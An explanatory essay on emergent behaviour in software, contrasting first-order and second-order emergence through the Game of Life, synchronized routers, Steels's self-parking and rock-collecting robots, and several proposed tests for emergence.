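# First-order and second-order emergence in software, and why emergent behaviour is hard to predict

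## What does it mean for a program's behaviour to be emergent?

A system's behaviour is emergent when it arises from interactions among the system's parts and nobody wrote it into any of them. Traffic jams, for example, arise from interactions among cars, although no driver intends them. This matters in software because people can build a program from parts they understand completely and still find that the whole does something they never planned. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, expected unwanted behaviour of this kind to become more common as software grows more complex, interconnected and widely distributed.

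The word goes back to the English writer George Henry Lewes, who in 1875 called an effect "emergent" if it was not the sum of its causes. British philosophers built a theory of nature on the idea in the 1920s. Computing researchers adopted a more modest version in the 1980s and 1990s, especially in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Artificial life researchers also began to distinguish a property that nobody programmed in (first-order emergence) from one that also gives the system a new function (second-order emergence).

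### The Game of Life

The standard example is small enough to work through by hand. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced it to the readers of *Scientific American* as a pastime for a checkerboard and a supply of counters. Somebody sets out a starting pattern on a square grid, unlimited in principle, and after that there are no choices to make. Each cell of the grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. From one generation to the next:

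- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All the cells change at the same moment. The glider is a pattern of five live cells, and these are its first four generations, with O for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
start      gen 1      gen 2      gen 3      gen 4
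. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell in the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and stay live. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and become live, one directly above the left end of the row of three and one directly beneath its middle. Applying the same rules three more times gives generation 4, which is the starting pattern moved one cell down and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, the glider keeps moving one cell diagonally every four generations for ever.

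Yet nothing in the rules concerns movement. Each cell stays in place and switches between live and dead according to how many of its neighbours are live. A program that runs the Game of Life needs no variable for a glider's position or direction, and a programmer could write it correctly without having heard of gliders.

The cells are the system's *components*, the parts that each follow a rule. The rule is *local* because it refers only to the cell's own state and the states of the cells next to it. The grid's *global behaviour* is what it does as a whole over many generations, and describing it usually takes terms that don't apply to a single component (a cell cannot head south-east). The glider's travel is *emergent behaviour* because the components produce it together and nobody wrote it into their rule. In other systems, the components may be robots in a group, machines on a network,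 or whole programs.

According to Gardner, Conway experimented for a long time to find rules that would make the fate of a population unpredictable. But he did not design the glider, which he and his colleagues found by following how patterns changed.

### Weak emergence

Someone can know a system's rules without knowing how it will behave. Many later writers start from the account of this gap in Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). Take a system S made of many small parts, and a rule D that fixes how the states of those parts change from moment to moment. Let P be some large-scale state of S, such as "the pattern has stopped growing". P is weakly emergent if it can be derived from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly and watching whether P appears. The external conditions are the starting state, any later input from outside, and any chance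 events. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, describe this combination as predictability with incompressibility, meaning that P can be predicted, but not by any method shorter than simulation.

Bedau's clearest example is another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, the R pentomino. It grows rapidly and irregularly, and emits gliders as it grows. In 1970 Gardner reported that Conway had followed it for 460 generations and still did not know whether it would grow for ever. It settles down after 1,103 generations, but Bedau knew of no way to find that out except by running the pattern.

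The glider is a poor example of weak emergence in this strict sense. Working out four generations by hand is enough to establish that a lone glider will be a million cells away after four million generations, and Bedau himself treats a lone glider as a case that needs no simulation. Finding out whether a given scatter of live cells will produce a glider does require simulation. Bedau ran two random starting fields. One had produced a glider by generation 26 and the other had produced none by generation 115, and nothing about the starting fields indicated this difference. Weak emergence is still compatible with good statistics, since one can run many random fields and measure how often gliders appear. The philosopher David Chalmers counts gliders as a clear case of weak emergence, but his *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) uses a looser definition, on which a pattern is weakly emergent if it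 is unexpected given the rules. It seems best to let "emergent behaviour" include the glider and to keep "weak emergence" for Bedau's stricter notion.

Rushby argues in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that weak emergence reflects the weakness of current theories, and that a property stops being emergent once somebody learns to explain it. Bedau's definition is meant to block this objection. It depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. That seems right as a definition, but Rushby has a point in practice, because proofs that no shortcut exists are rare. Bedau can cite a proof that no single method can determine, for every Life pattern, whether it ever settles, but he admits he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. So when somebody calls a particular behaviour weakly emergent,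 the evidence is usually that people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

The notion of weak emergence may also be too broad. Even a knife's capacity to slice bread might be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. Bedau accepts this, saying that weak emergence is the rule in complex systems and that most instances are dull. We therefore learn little from the label alone about whether a behaviour matters or benefits the system that produced it.

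### Why software does not need strong emergence

Strong emergence is the much bolder claim that a whole can have causal powers beyond those its parts contribute, and that these powers act directly on the parts. If so, even a perfect calculation from the parts upward would give the wrong answer. Bedau, criticizing the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's account, finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old. Chalmers is more receptive. He defines strong emergence as the case where truths about the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear case.

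Weak emergence is enough to explain what software does. A processor computes each state of a running program from the previous state, the instructions and any input. If a pattern inside the program had a causal power of its own, some location in memory would have to take a value that these do not determine. An engineer who saw such a value would look for a hardware fault. Running the program again with the same inputs and random numbers, under the same conditions, reproduces the surprising behaviour. Chalmers's exception does not change this, since his argument is about what it feels like to be a system, and he knows of no compelling evidence for new causes of behaviour.

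One dissent uses the Game of Life itself. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models of the whole population predicted its large-scale properties well once he had fitted them to simulation data, while a model that worked upward from the cells failed badly. This shows how hard it is to predict the population from the cells, but only the predictive model failed. Running the rules still produces every cell of every generation. The result therefore looks like evidence for Bedau's point that shortcuts are scarce, not evidence that the population has powers the cells lack.

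### Bugs and planned results

Emergent behaviour can appear even when every component does exactly what its author meant. An ordinary bug, by contrast, is a mistake in a component, where the programmer wrote something other than what they meant, and somebody can find the line and correct it.

A well-documented case comes from computer networks. Routers, the machines that pass traffic between parts of a network, update one another by sending routing messages at intervals. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, each router on the local network sent one every 120 seconds, by its own timer. Network designers usually assumed that such messages would stay spread out, because they came from separate machines that started at random moments. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, report that within hours of a restart all the routers were sending their messages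 in unison.

In their model, this can happen because a router resets its timer only after it has finished preparing its own message and processing any that arrived in the meantime. If two routers happen to send at nearly the same moment, each has to process the other's message as well as prepare its own, so both finish late and restart their timers at about the same time. The two then tend to stay synchronized, and other routers can join them one at a time. Adding a single router can abruptly change a network from no synchronization to complete synchronization.

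No router was faulty, and an engineer who tested one router alone would have found nothing, because a single router cannot be synchronized. One could call the timer rule a design mistake, and a large enough random delay in each timer cures the problem. Floyd and Jacobson warn, however, that changing the rule to remove one instance of synchronization is likely to make another appear. Rushby points out more generally that engineers can verify every component and every listed requirement, and the system can still fail on a requirement that nobody thought to list, perhaps because it only makes sense for the whole system. The line between a bug and emergent misbehaviour is not perfectly clear, and faulty components can interact too. The useful test is whether repairing a component to match its author's intention would remove the problem.

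A planned result that is merely complicated is a different case. No single line of a payroll program contains the company's wage bill, which comes from thousands of lines working together. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, calls this "simple intentional" emergence because he counts any property as emergent if no basic element of the system has it. That definition is too broad, because nearly all working software meets it. Chalmers notes that on such a definition filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties too.

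He himself suggests, more helpfully, that a property is emergent when it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. The wage bill fails this test because somebody arranged all those lines to produce it. An operating system that starts to overload at around 35 users, an example he takes from Douglas Hofstadter, passes because the number 35 is nowhere in its design. The test will sometimes give an unclear answer, since goals are not always easy to establish after the fact.

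### Trained models and agents

In all these examples, people wrote the components' rules. Developers make most current AI systems differently, which affects what "nobody wrote it" can mean.

In ordinary programming, a person decides what the program should do in each kind of case and writes instructions for it. To produce a *trained model*, people instead write a very large formula, usually a neural network, with adjustable numbers in it (often billions of them), and a separate procedure for adjusting those numbers. The network is made of simple units, each of which adds up the signals that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. During training, the procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.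 The resulting numbers determine what the model does, and no person chose any of them individually. Someone who wants to know why a trained model did something has only these numbers to examine, whereas in an ordinary program they could look for the responsible line.

Chalmers included neural networks, along with the Game of Life, on his short list of core examples of emergence. They fit because their units are components that each follow a simple local rule. However, the trainers chose the training examples and the measure of error, so an ability they trained for is hardly unplanned, even though nobody wrote the code for it.

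Developers train a *language model* on a great deal of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can produce whole documents, including computer code, by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers often train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes an attempt, a person or another program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because this requires only a way of scoring attempts, not examples of the right answer, a model can arrive at methods that nobody demonstrated to it.

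An *agent* is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model inside a loop. An ordinary program gives the model the goal and the situation so far, and the model produces a command, such as to search the web or change a file. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again, until the task is finished or something stops it. Several agents can work as a team by passing messages and sharing files. Each agent is then a component in the same sense as a cell in the Game of Life, though its rule is much more complicated, and the team may behave in ways that no agent's instructions describe.

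## What is the difference between first-order and second-order emergence?

Emergent behaviour is sometimes useful to the system that produces it, but not always. A glider does nothing for the grid it crosses, and the synchronized routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory caused problems for their own network. The terms "first-order" and "second-order" for this difference come from *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence* (Steels, 1994), a review of attempts to build robots that can keep themselves running in a changing environment.

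The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reports his definitions in *Narratives of Artificial Life*. First-order emergence is a property that nobody explicitly programmed in, and second-order emergence is an emergent behaviour that adds functionality to the system. Every second-order case is therefore also a first-order case.

In her main text, Hayles requires that an emergent property come from interactions between components. This excludes a typo in one line of code, which "not explicitly programmed in" would cover if taken literally.

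### The functional sense and the evolutionary sense

The meaning of second-order emergence is less clear, because Hayles describes it in more than one way. In an endnote, Hayles gives the definition above and says artificial life researchers wanted second-order emergence because a system that has it "can use its own emergent properties to create an upward spiral" of further evolution. Researchers hope the spiral will follow in this account, but in the main text it seems to follow automatically, since a system that achieves second-order emergence "has in effect evolved the capacity to evolve".

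Hayles goes further in *The Power of Simulation*, defining second-order emergence as what arises when a system develops a behaviour that makes it better at developing adaptive behaviours. She credits Steels with the term, and the biologist Richard Dawkins with the point about evolving a capacity to evolve.

In the *functional sense* of second-order emergence, the emergent behaviour only has to do something useful for the system. In the *evolutionary sense*, it must also help the system develop further new behaviour. A system can meet the first condition without meeting the second, because it can gain a useful behaviour and be no better than before at gaining others. Someone who confuses the two senses could take evidence that a system does something useful as evidence that it is becoming able to improve itself.

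The functional sense is probably closer to what Steels had in mind. He had already written about "emergent functionality", meaning a function that a system needs but nobody explicitly designs. It arises as a side effect of the parts interacting with one another or with their surroundings. In *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*, Steels compares a brick building with Buckminster Fuller's geodesic domes. A brick wall can carry a load because each brick is rigid, whereas a dome can carry one because the stresses in its parts balance. The dome gains this function suddenly, when the builders put in the last piece, but nobody would expect it to develop another.

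The evolutionary sense of second-order emergence owes more to Hayles's account of what the field hoped for. *Narratives of Artificial Life* presents that account as part of a picture of the universe as one vast computer, which Hayles goes on to criticize. The sense is still worth keeping because, if a system's emergent behaviour made further improvements easier to reach, its current behaviour would be a poor guide to its later behaviour, which would matter more than one extra function.

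### Robots that park themselves

Two behaviours in a single robot show the difference between first-order emergence and emergence in the functional sense. *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes small robots that Steels built out of Lego, with rechargeable batteries, light sensors and bumpers. They shared an arena with a charging station that gave off blue light. One rule kept a robot moving forward, another turned it towards the side with more blue light, and a third made it back off and turn away from anything its bumpers touched. All the rules ran at once.

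The robot approached the station in a regular zigzag, but it had no rule to go forward, turn left by some angle and go forward again. The zigzag came from the steering rule and the robot's changing position relative to the light as it moved. It is first-order emergence and apparently not second-order, since the robot would have charged just as well if it had arrived in a straight line.

The robot's behaviour at the station is different. If it hit the side, it backed away and the light drew it in again, until it ended up between the walls, in position to charge. Steels calls this parking behaviour "a very clear example of an emergent functionality". He notes that a programmer could have written a parking routine, but nobody did, and the robot still parked reliably. Since a robot that cannot charge soon stops working, the parking is emergent in the functional sense.

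You cannot safely judge whether a behaviour has a function by how it looks. The arena also contained boxes with yellow lamps, which drew on the same electricity supply as the charging station. Yellow light attracted the robots too, so they repeatedly ran into the boxes, and the knocks dimmed the lamps. This left more current for whichever robot was charging. People who did not know the design described the robots as cooperating, though Steels had programmed no explicit cooperation. Their impression happened to fit, but we can say the knocking had a function only because of its effect on the current. Hayles found that audiences watching simulated creatures on video invariably credited them with motives and strategies, even when they knew they were watching a program's output.

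### Robots that collect rocks

The parking robots show that emergent behaviour can be useful, but a simulation in Steels's 1990 paper is the best example of how much difference it makes. In the simulation, a vehicle has landed on a distant planet with a group of small robots, which have to find samples of a valuable rock and carry them back to the vehicle. The samples lie in clusters in unknown places. The robots have no map, and messages from Earth take too long for anyone there to steer them.

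Steels first works out the best possible result. Suppose there are *n* samples at distance *d* from the vehicle, and a robot covers one unit of distance in one time step. A single robot that always went straight to the samples and straight back would need 2*nd* steps. If *m* robots shared the work evenly, they would need 2*nd*/*m* steps. With as many robots as samples, the job would take one round trip.

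Real robots fall short of this because they have to search. For each sample, a robot spends time finding it and then time bringing it back. Steels tried three sets of rules, each adding to the one before, and they affect these two times differently.

**Wandering at random.** In the simplest version, a robot follows these rules:

- choose a direction at random and move that way;
- on meeting an obstacle, make a random turn;
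- on sensing a sample, pick it up, unless already carrying one;
- on sensing the vehicle while carrying a sample, put the sample down.

This method is slow, but it works, because a robot that wanders at random in a limited area will eventually reach every point in it, including the rocks and the vehicle. The method is also robust. For example, if a robot accidentally drops its sample, that robot or another will come across the sample again.

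Steels ran the simulation with 100 samples, doubling the number of robots from 8 up to 256, and averaged the times over 50 runs. Adding robots shortened the search because it was more likely that one would be close to the rocks. But the average return time stayed the same, because a robot carrying a sample had to wander until it got home, and the other robots couldn't help it. Adding robots could therefore never bring the group near the ideal time.

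Steels next had the vehicle emit a signal that fades with distance, which he suggests could be a sound. In the simulation, the signal was a number in each cell of a grid, which spread to neighbouring cells and gradually decayed. A robot carrying a sample moved towards louder sound. A robot without one moved towards quieter sound until no neighbouring cell was quieter than its own, then turned back. The robots now swept out from the vehicle and back in pulses, and none could get lost for long.

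This cut the time to carry a sample home to the minimum set by the distance between the rocks and the vehicle. But with 8 robots the whole job still took about 25,000 steps, compared with roughly 30,000 for random wandering, because the robots had always spent most of their time searching. A robot had no memory of where it had been, so one that found a rich cluster took a single sample home and then had to find the cluster again. Its discovery didn't help the other robots either.

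**Leaving a trail.** The last addition was a supply of markers, which Steels calls crumbs, and three more rules:

- while carrying a sample, drop two crumbs;
- when not carrying one, pick up one crumb wherever there are any;
- when not carrying one, move towards the highest concentration of crumbs nearby.

The first robot to find rocks leaves a line of crumbs on its way home. Robots without samples follow the line when they come across it, and some reach the rocks. Each robot removes one crumb from every cell it crosses on the way out and adds two on the way back, so every completed round trip leaves the trail one crumb thicker. A thicker trail brings more robots to the rocks, and their return trips thicken it further.

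In general, if *r* loaded robots and *e* empty ones cross a cell, the number of crumbs in it changes by 2*r* − *e*, as long as there are crumbs to pick up. The trail grows where there is more than one loaded robot for every two empty ones and shrinks where there are fewer. In a run that Steels describes, a rush of empty robots heading for the rocks wore the trail down considerably, then the same robots came back loaded and restored it. At the busiest point, all but one of the robots were on the trail. When the rocks ran out, *r* fell to zero, the robots still walking the trail picked up what was left of it, and the group scattered to search again.

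With the trail, 8 robots took about 2,500 steps to collect the 100 samples, a tenth of what they had needed with the sound alone. With 256 robots, it took slightly under 1,000 steps. Using 32 times as many robots cut the time only to about two-fifths because a trail cannot help robots find the first sample, and most of the remaining wasted time came before they found it. In one run with 16 robots, the search time had dropped by about the 17th sample to the time needed to travel between the vehicle and the rocks. It stayed there except for two samples whose finders took a longer route.

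### How to classify the trail

The rules in the list refer to crumbs, samples and the sound in nearby cells, but not to a trail. Steels points out that neither the strengthening of the trail nor its disappearance is programmed in. The direction of travel surprised him more. An empty robot on the trail tends to head for the rocks, though no rule specifies which end they are at, because crumbs are denser, on average, near the rocks. It also helps that most empty robots join the trail at the vehicle, where their sweeping movement keeps returning them.

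Steels had nevertheless decided, before writing the rules, that the robots should form a trail that would appear when there were rocks, reinforce itself and then vanish. The trail would therefore fail the test Chalmers suggests, which requires that an emergent property not be one of the designer's goals. It meets the definition Hayles reports, because nobody wrote it into any robot, although people disagree about how much a designer can arrange before a result counts as programmed in.

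The trail clearly meets the functional sense. Steels ran the same task with and without it, and with 8 robots it made the work ten times faster. The trail also meets a narrower version that Hayles gives in her main text, where she adds that the functions that matter most to artificial life researchers are those that let a system process information. She cites the researcher Christopher Langton, for whom computation requires a system to store, transfer and modify information. The trail stores the location of the rocks on the ground, transfers it to any robot that comes across the trail, and changes as the rocks run out. The robots themselves remember only whether they are exploring or returning.

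But the trail is not second-order in the evolutionary sense. It cannot change the robots' rules, which are the same at the end of a run as at the start. Steels reports that the group goes back to its original behaviour once the rocks are gone. The robots would be no better at finding a second cluster elsewhere than they were at finding the first. The trail is therefore a counterexample to the step from "adds a function" to "has evolved the capacity to evolve". Hayles may be right that researchers wanted the function for the sake of the evolution, but they could get the function without any evolution.

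For the trail to count as second-order emergence in the evolutionary sense, the group of robots would first have to evolve. It would do so if the robots could copy their rules with small random changes, and those that brought home more rocks made more copies. The trail would also have to help the group evolve by making useful changes easier to find. For example, it might create an advantage for robots that step aside when they meet a loaded robot coming the other way, a habit that would help little on open ground. The trail would then have raised the group's *evolvability*, its capacity to produce variations that improve it. Researchers can look for such effects in programs like Thomas Ray's Tierra, where pieces of self-copying code mutate and compete, but Steels's robots had nothing that could mutate.

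### Two other uses of the phrase

Writers also use "second-order" for ideas that have little to do with function. The mathematician Nils Baas uses it to count levels. As *Artificiality in Social Sciences* sets out his scheme, one begins with first-order structures, which are whatever one takes as basic: objects, organizations, even concepts. Their interactions produce a second-order structure:

*S*² = *R*(*S*¹, *Obs*¹, *Int*¹)

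Here *S*¹ stands for the first-order structures, *Obs*¹ for what an observer can detect about them, *Int*¹ for their interactions, and *R* for the result. A property is emergent if the second-order structure has it and the first-order structures do not. Second-order structures can interact to form third-order ones, and so on, and Baas calls the outcome a *hyperstructure*.

In the Game of Life, the cells would be first-order structures and a glider a second-order structure, while a larger pattern made of interacting gliders could be third-order. Under Baas's scheme, the glider's travel is a property of a second-order structure, but under Steels's it is only first-order emergence. The two classifications can easily differ because Baas does not require the new property to do anything. *Elements of a Theory of Simulation*, which uses a version of his scheme, gives the example of two independent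 coin flips. The joint distribution of heads and tails counts as emergent because neither coin has one by itself, but it has no influence on either coin.

According to *The Self-Organizing Symbiotic Agent*, second-order structures in Baas's sense appear fairly easily in simulations, but reaching the third order and beyond without outside interference is hard. This differs from the evolutionary sense, although both involve building on what has already emerged. Many levels of structure could come from fixed rules, and a system could become more evolvable without adding a level.

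Baas's scheme depends on an observer, and *Elements of a Theory of Simulation* allows the observer to be inside the system. Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist who simulates societies on computers, uses the term second-order emergence for a case of this kind, in which the agents in a simulation recognise an emergent pattern and react to it. Drivers do this when they hear about a traffic jam and take another road. Robots on the crumb trail do not, because each robot senses only the crumbs around it and cannot detect that they form a trail. The trail is therefore second-order in the functional sense but not in Gilbert's. The drivers' reaction meets Gilbert's condition even if it only moves the jam to another road, which would add no function to the traffic system.

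Gilbert's use suits human societies, where people constantly respond to institutions and reputations that nobody designed. But it is a poor substitute for the other two senses, because recognising a pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it.

### A three-step test

To classify a behaviour, one can ask these questions in order, and stop at the first answer that rules out going further:

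1. Did anyone specify the behaviour?
2. Does the system use it?
3. Does that use change what the system can become?

The first question is whether the behaviour was specified in the components' rules or in the instructions people gave them. If nobody specified it and it comes from the components' interactions, it is at least first-order emergence. One helpful check is whether describing the behaviour requires terms that a description of the components does not need. For example, "trail" passes this check because the components can be described without it, whereas describing them requires the word "crumb". *Artificiality in Social Sciences* reports that Steels considered this criterion sufficient for emergence in 1997.

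The best evidence on the second question, whether the system uses the behaviour, comes from removing the behaviour and measuring how well the system does without it. Steels's runs with and without crumbs are close to this. A system uses a behaviour if it does its task better, or lasts longer, because of it, even without awareness or intention. If it does, the behaviour is emergent in the functional sense. The answer can change over time, since a side effect that does nothing today may become useful when conditions change.

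The third question is the hardest to answer well. It only arises for systems that can change and keep the changes. Answering it requires comparing how such a system develops with and without the behaviour, and finding that more, or better, new behaviour appears with it. Improvement alone is not enough evidence, because the system might have improved just as much without the behaviour.

A system can learn without showing second-order emergence. Hayles describes Genghis, a six-legged robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nobody programmed its gait. Each leg has rules for keeping itself steady while the other five move, and after stumbling for a few seconds the robot walks smoothly. The gait is useful, but Genghis has to learn it again every time someone switches it on, and there is no sign that walking makes it any better at learning something else.

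Applied to the cases so far, the test gives these answers:

| Behaviour | Did anyone specify it? | Does the system use it? | Does that use change what the system can become? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll program's wage bill | Yes | – | – |
| Synchronized routing messages | No | No | – |
| The Lego robot's zigzag | No | No | – |
| The Lego robot's parking | No | Yes | No |
| Genghis's gait | No | Yes | No |
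| The crumb trail | No | Yes | No |

The last column has no "yes" because none of these systems carries forward a change that its emergent behaviour made easier to reach.

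## How can one tell whether a behaviour was programmed in?

The first of those three questions, whether anyone specified the behaviour, seems answerable by reading the code carefully. A sceptic would say that it has no real answer, because a computer does only what its program and inputs determine. On this view, somebody programmed in everything the computer does, in that sense, and calling a behaviour "not programmed in" describes the programmer's failure to foresee it rather than the system itself.

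Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère raise the same worry about artificial life research in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*. They observe that a programmer starts debugging when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, but researchers may record unexpected behaviour in a society of simulated creatures as emergent without looking for the cause. Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, notes that scientists once denied there were any patterns in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture now famous for them, although the reaction's behaviour was the same before and after they changed their minds.

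But the objection confuses the claim that a behaviour *follows from* the program, which is true of everything the program does, with the claim that somebody *wrote it into* the program. The theorems of geometry all follow from the axioms, but most of them are not axioms themselves. Likewise, the glider's travel follows from the rules of the Game of Life, but those rules have no term for movement, however familiar gliders become. The sceptic is right that surprise depends on the observer, but calling a behaviour "not programmed in" need not mean that it is surprising.

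One cannot tell whether a behaviour was programmed in just by watching it. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes six evenly spaced agents moving round a circle at constant speed. An onlooker can record their positions perfectly and still not know whether each agent is following a circular path that somebody wrote for it or chasing the agent in front. Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is ultimately subjective, since it depends on what the observer perceives and already knows. It seems safer to conclude only that one has to know how the system produces the behaviour as well as what the behaviour is.

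### Different words for the whole

Steels's criterion is the simplest proposal. In Gessler's (1994) paraphrase, posted to a mailing list as *Emergent Properties*, the local behaviours of the components completely determine the global behaviour, which is also the sceptic's premise. The global behaviour is still emergent if describing it takes different descriptors from those that describe the local behaviours.

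Steels discussed a robot with two rules, one for avoiding obstacles and one for seeking walls. When both run at once, the robot travels alongside a wall. Steels called this emergent because the robot does not sense that it is keeping an equal distance from the wall, and neither rule uses that fact. An engineer can therefore check whether the robot's program senses or uses that distance. If a programmer had stored the distance and corrected the steering whenever the robot strayed from it, the robot might have taken the same path, but the wall-following would have been programmed in.

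Steels came to regard a behaviour as emergent if describing it requires different terms from those used to describe the underlying mechanism, but this test seems too broad. Vega and Nowzari mention light shows in which 400 drones form the image of a bird. A drone's flight plan might contain only positions, times and colours, with no term for a bird, so the image would count as emergent even though a choreographer drew it first.

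What the drone show lacks is interaction, and one proposal isolates exactly that. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, define a set of emergent states as

*L*ξ = *L*whole − *L*sum

Here *L*whole is the set of states the system can reach when its components interact, and *L*sum is the set formed by combining what the components would do separately. The two sets are the same if the drones ignore one another. When the six agents chase each other, the circle is in *L*whole but not in *L*sum, because an agent with nobody to chase would not move in a circle.

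This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised, but it takes a lot of work to apply. Ten components with ten possible states each have ten billion combinations, and Szabo and Teo devote much of their work to reducing such numbers. Someone also has to look through the leftover states and identify a property worth naming, such as flocking.

### A test built on surprise

Ronald and colleagues take the opposite approach and make surprise part of the definition. They were inspired by Alan Turing, who proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by whether a person could tell it from a human in conversation. Their emergence test has three conditions:

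1. **Design.** The designer describes local interactions between components in a language *L*₁.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's global behaviour in a language *L*₂.
3. **Surprise.** The two languages differ, and the observer cannot easily see how the interactions in *L*₁ cause the behaviour in *L*₂.

One of their cases is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. The design language describes the ant's single moves, which meets the first condition. At each move, the ant steps forward one cell. If the new cell is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. If the cell is black, the ant paints it white and turns left.

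For the second, someone who knows these rules watches tens of thousands of moves and reports that the ant has begun to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction for ever. To describe this, the observer needs words that the rules do not use.

The third condition depends on how hard it is to predict the highway from the rules. Working through the first few moves by hand does not help much. On a white grid, the first four moves paint a two-by-two black square and return the ant to its starting position and direction, and nothing about the square suggests a highway. Ronald and colleagues are still surprised by the highway, so they diagnose emergence.

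The observer has to know the design, so a behaviour cannot pass the test just because the observer doesn't know the code. People are easily surprised, so the test depends on how quickly the surprise wears off. The wall-following robot passes Steels's criterion but fails this test, because anyone who knows that it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles can soon work out what it will do.

Simulated flocking is harder to classify. Each bird steers to avoid crowding its neighbours, to match their heading and to stay near them, and the flock parts around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence when it was first reported in 1987, but that one could now argue it no longer qualifies, because its wide use in computer graphics has removed the surprise. The rules have not changed since 1987, so if flocking can stop counting as emergent,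 the label does not describe the program alone. Ronald and colleagues accept that whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

Perhaps the third condition is best read as a rough measure of how much explaining a behaviour needs. Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, discuss a way to put a number on something similar:

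*E* = *C*exp − *C*obs

*C*exp is the complexity the observer expects the system to have, measured by the shortest description available, and *C*obs is the complexity the observer finds. *E* is the size of the emergence. Before the highway appears, someone describing the ant's grid may have to list the cells one by one. Afterwards, one block of the pattern and an instruction to repeat it can describe a highway of any length, so the drop in complexity is large. The number still depends on the observer's expectations and descriptive tools, but it makes them explicit.

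Some behaviour continues to surprise an engineer even after testing has shown it to be reliable. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) compares two imaginary office robots. One is a mail cart that follows lines on the floor, and its engineer expects no surprises. The other collects rubbish, and its engineer produced it by simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies a design and keeps the variants that score best. In tests, it picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds. The engineer can rely on this figure but cannot fully explain the robot's strange paths in terms of its sensors and motors, and is amazed every time the subject comes to mind.

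Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", meaning surprise that is expected and stays within known bounds. They reserve "surprising surprise" for being taken completely aback. The distinction is useful because the word "predictable" tends to blur how well the robot will do with why it behaves as it does, and the engineer can predict the first without being able to explain the second.

### Emergence relative to a model

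An observer's surprise is hard to check after the fact. Peter Cariani, who also wrote about emergence in artificial life, instead defined emergence as a system's behaviour deviating from an observer's model of it. Ronald and colleagues suggest that anyone who takes this view should write down their expectations before looking for emergence. The behaviour can then be compared with those written expectations.

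The synchronized routers fit this definition well, because their synchronization was emergent relative to what network designers had assumed but not relative to Floyd and Jacobson's later model.

This clarity has a drawback. If the observer's model is the program itself, a simulation that runs correctly can never deviate from it, so nothing it does will ever be emergent, and the sceptic's objection becomes part of the definition. Cariani seems to have accepted something like this. He located the interesting emergent events in the ways simulations change how people think, "not in the simulations themselves".

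Cariani also classified emergence by how the observer must repair a failed model. According to *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems*, he called emergence *creative* if the observer needs new observables (kinds of measurement) to represent the system's new behaviour, and *combinatorial* if the existing ones are enough. The routers' behaviour looks combinatorial, since engineers could already record when each machine sent its messages.

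*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives a mathematical account of how far emergence depends on the observer, for deterministic systems with a finite number of discrete states. Under its definition, the only subjective factor that matters is the observer's formal theory. Measurement errors, the choice of measuring method and the computation needed to process the data do not change whether a behaviour counts as emergent. Two observers with the same theory should therefore broadly agree.

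### Patterns that the system itself uses

Crutchfield asked about the standard examples of emergence, "for whom has the emergence occurred?" A particle on a random walk traces a fractal, but the fractal is new only to the analyst who notices it. Crutchfield calls this *pattern formation* and uses *intrinsic emergence* for cases where the system itself takes advantage of the pattern.

Crutchfield's example is a market. Traders decide what to produce and which shares to hold partly by looking at prices, and the prices arise from all their decisions together. This pattern matters inside the market whether or not an economist is studying it. Crutchfield keeps the observer but moves it inside the system, where it is any part that can process enough information to exploit the pattern. He allows a "model" to exist implicitly in how something behaves, so a robot that heads for the nearest crumbs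 would presumably count as an observer even without any concept of a trail.

This is close to second-order emergence in the functional sense, and Crutchfield also says that the pattern gives the system additional functionality. So does second-order emergence depend less on an observer than first-order emergence does?

Anyone can repeat Steels's comparison of rock collection with and without the trail, and the result will not change as people get used to trails, whereas the verdict on flocking changed as flocking became familiar.

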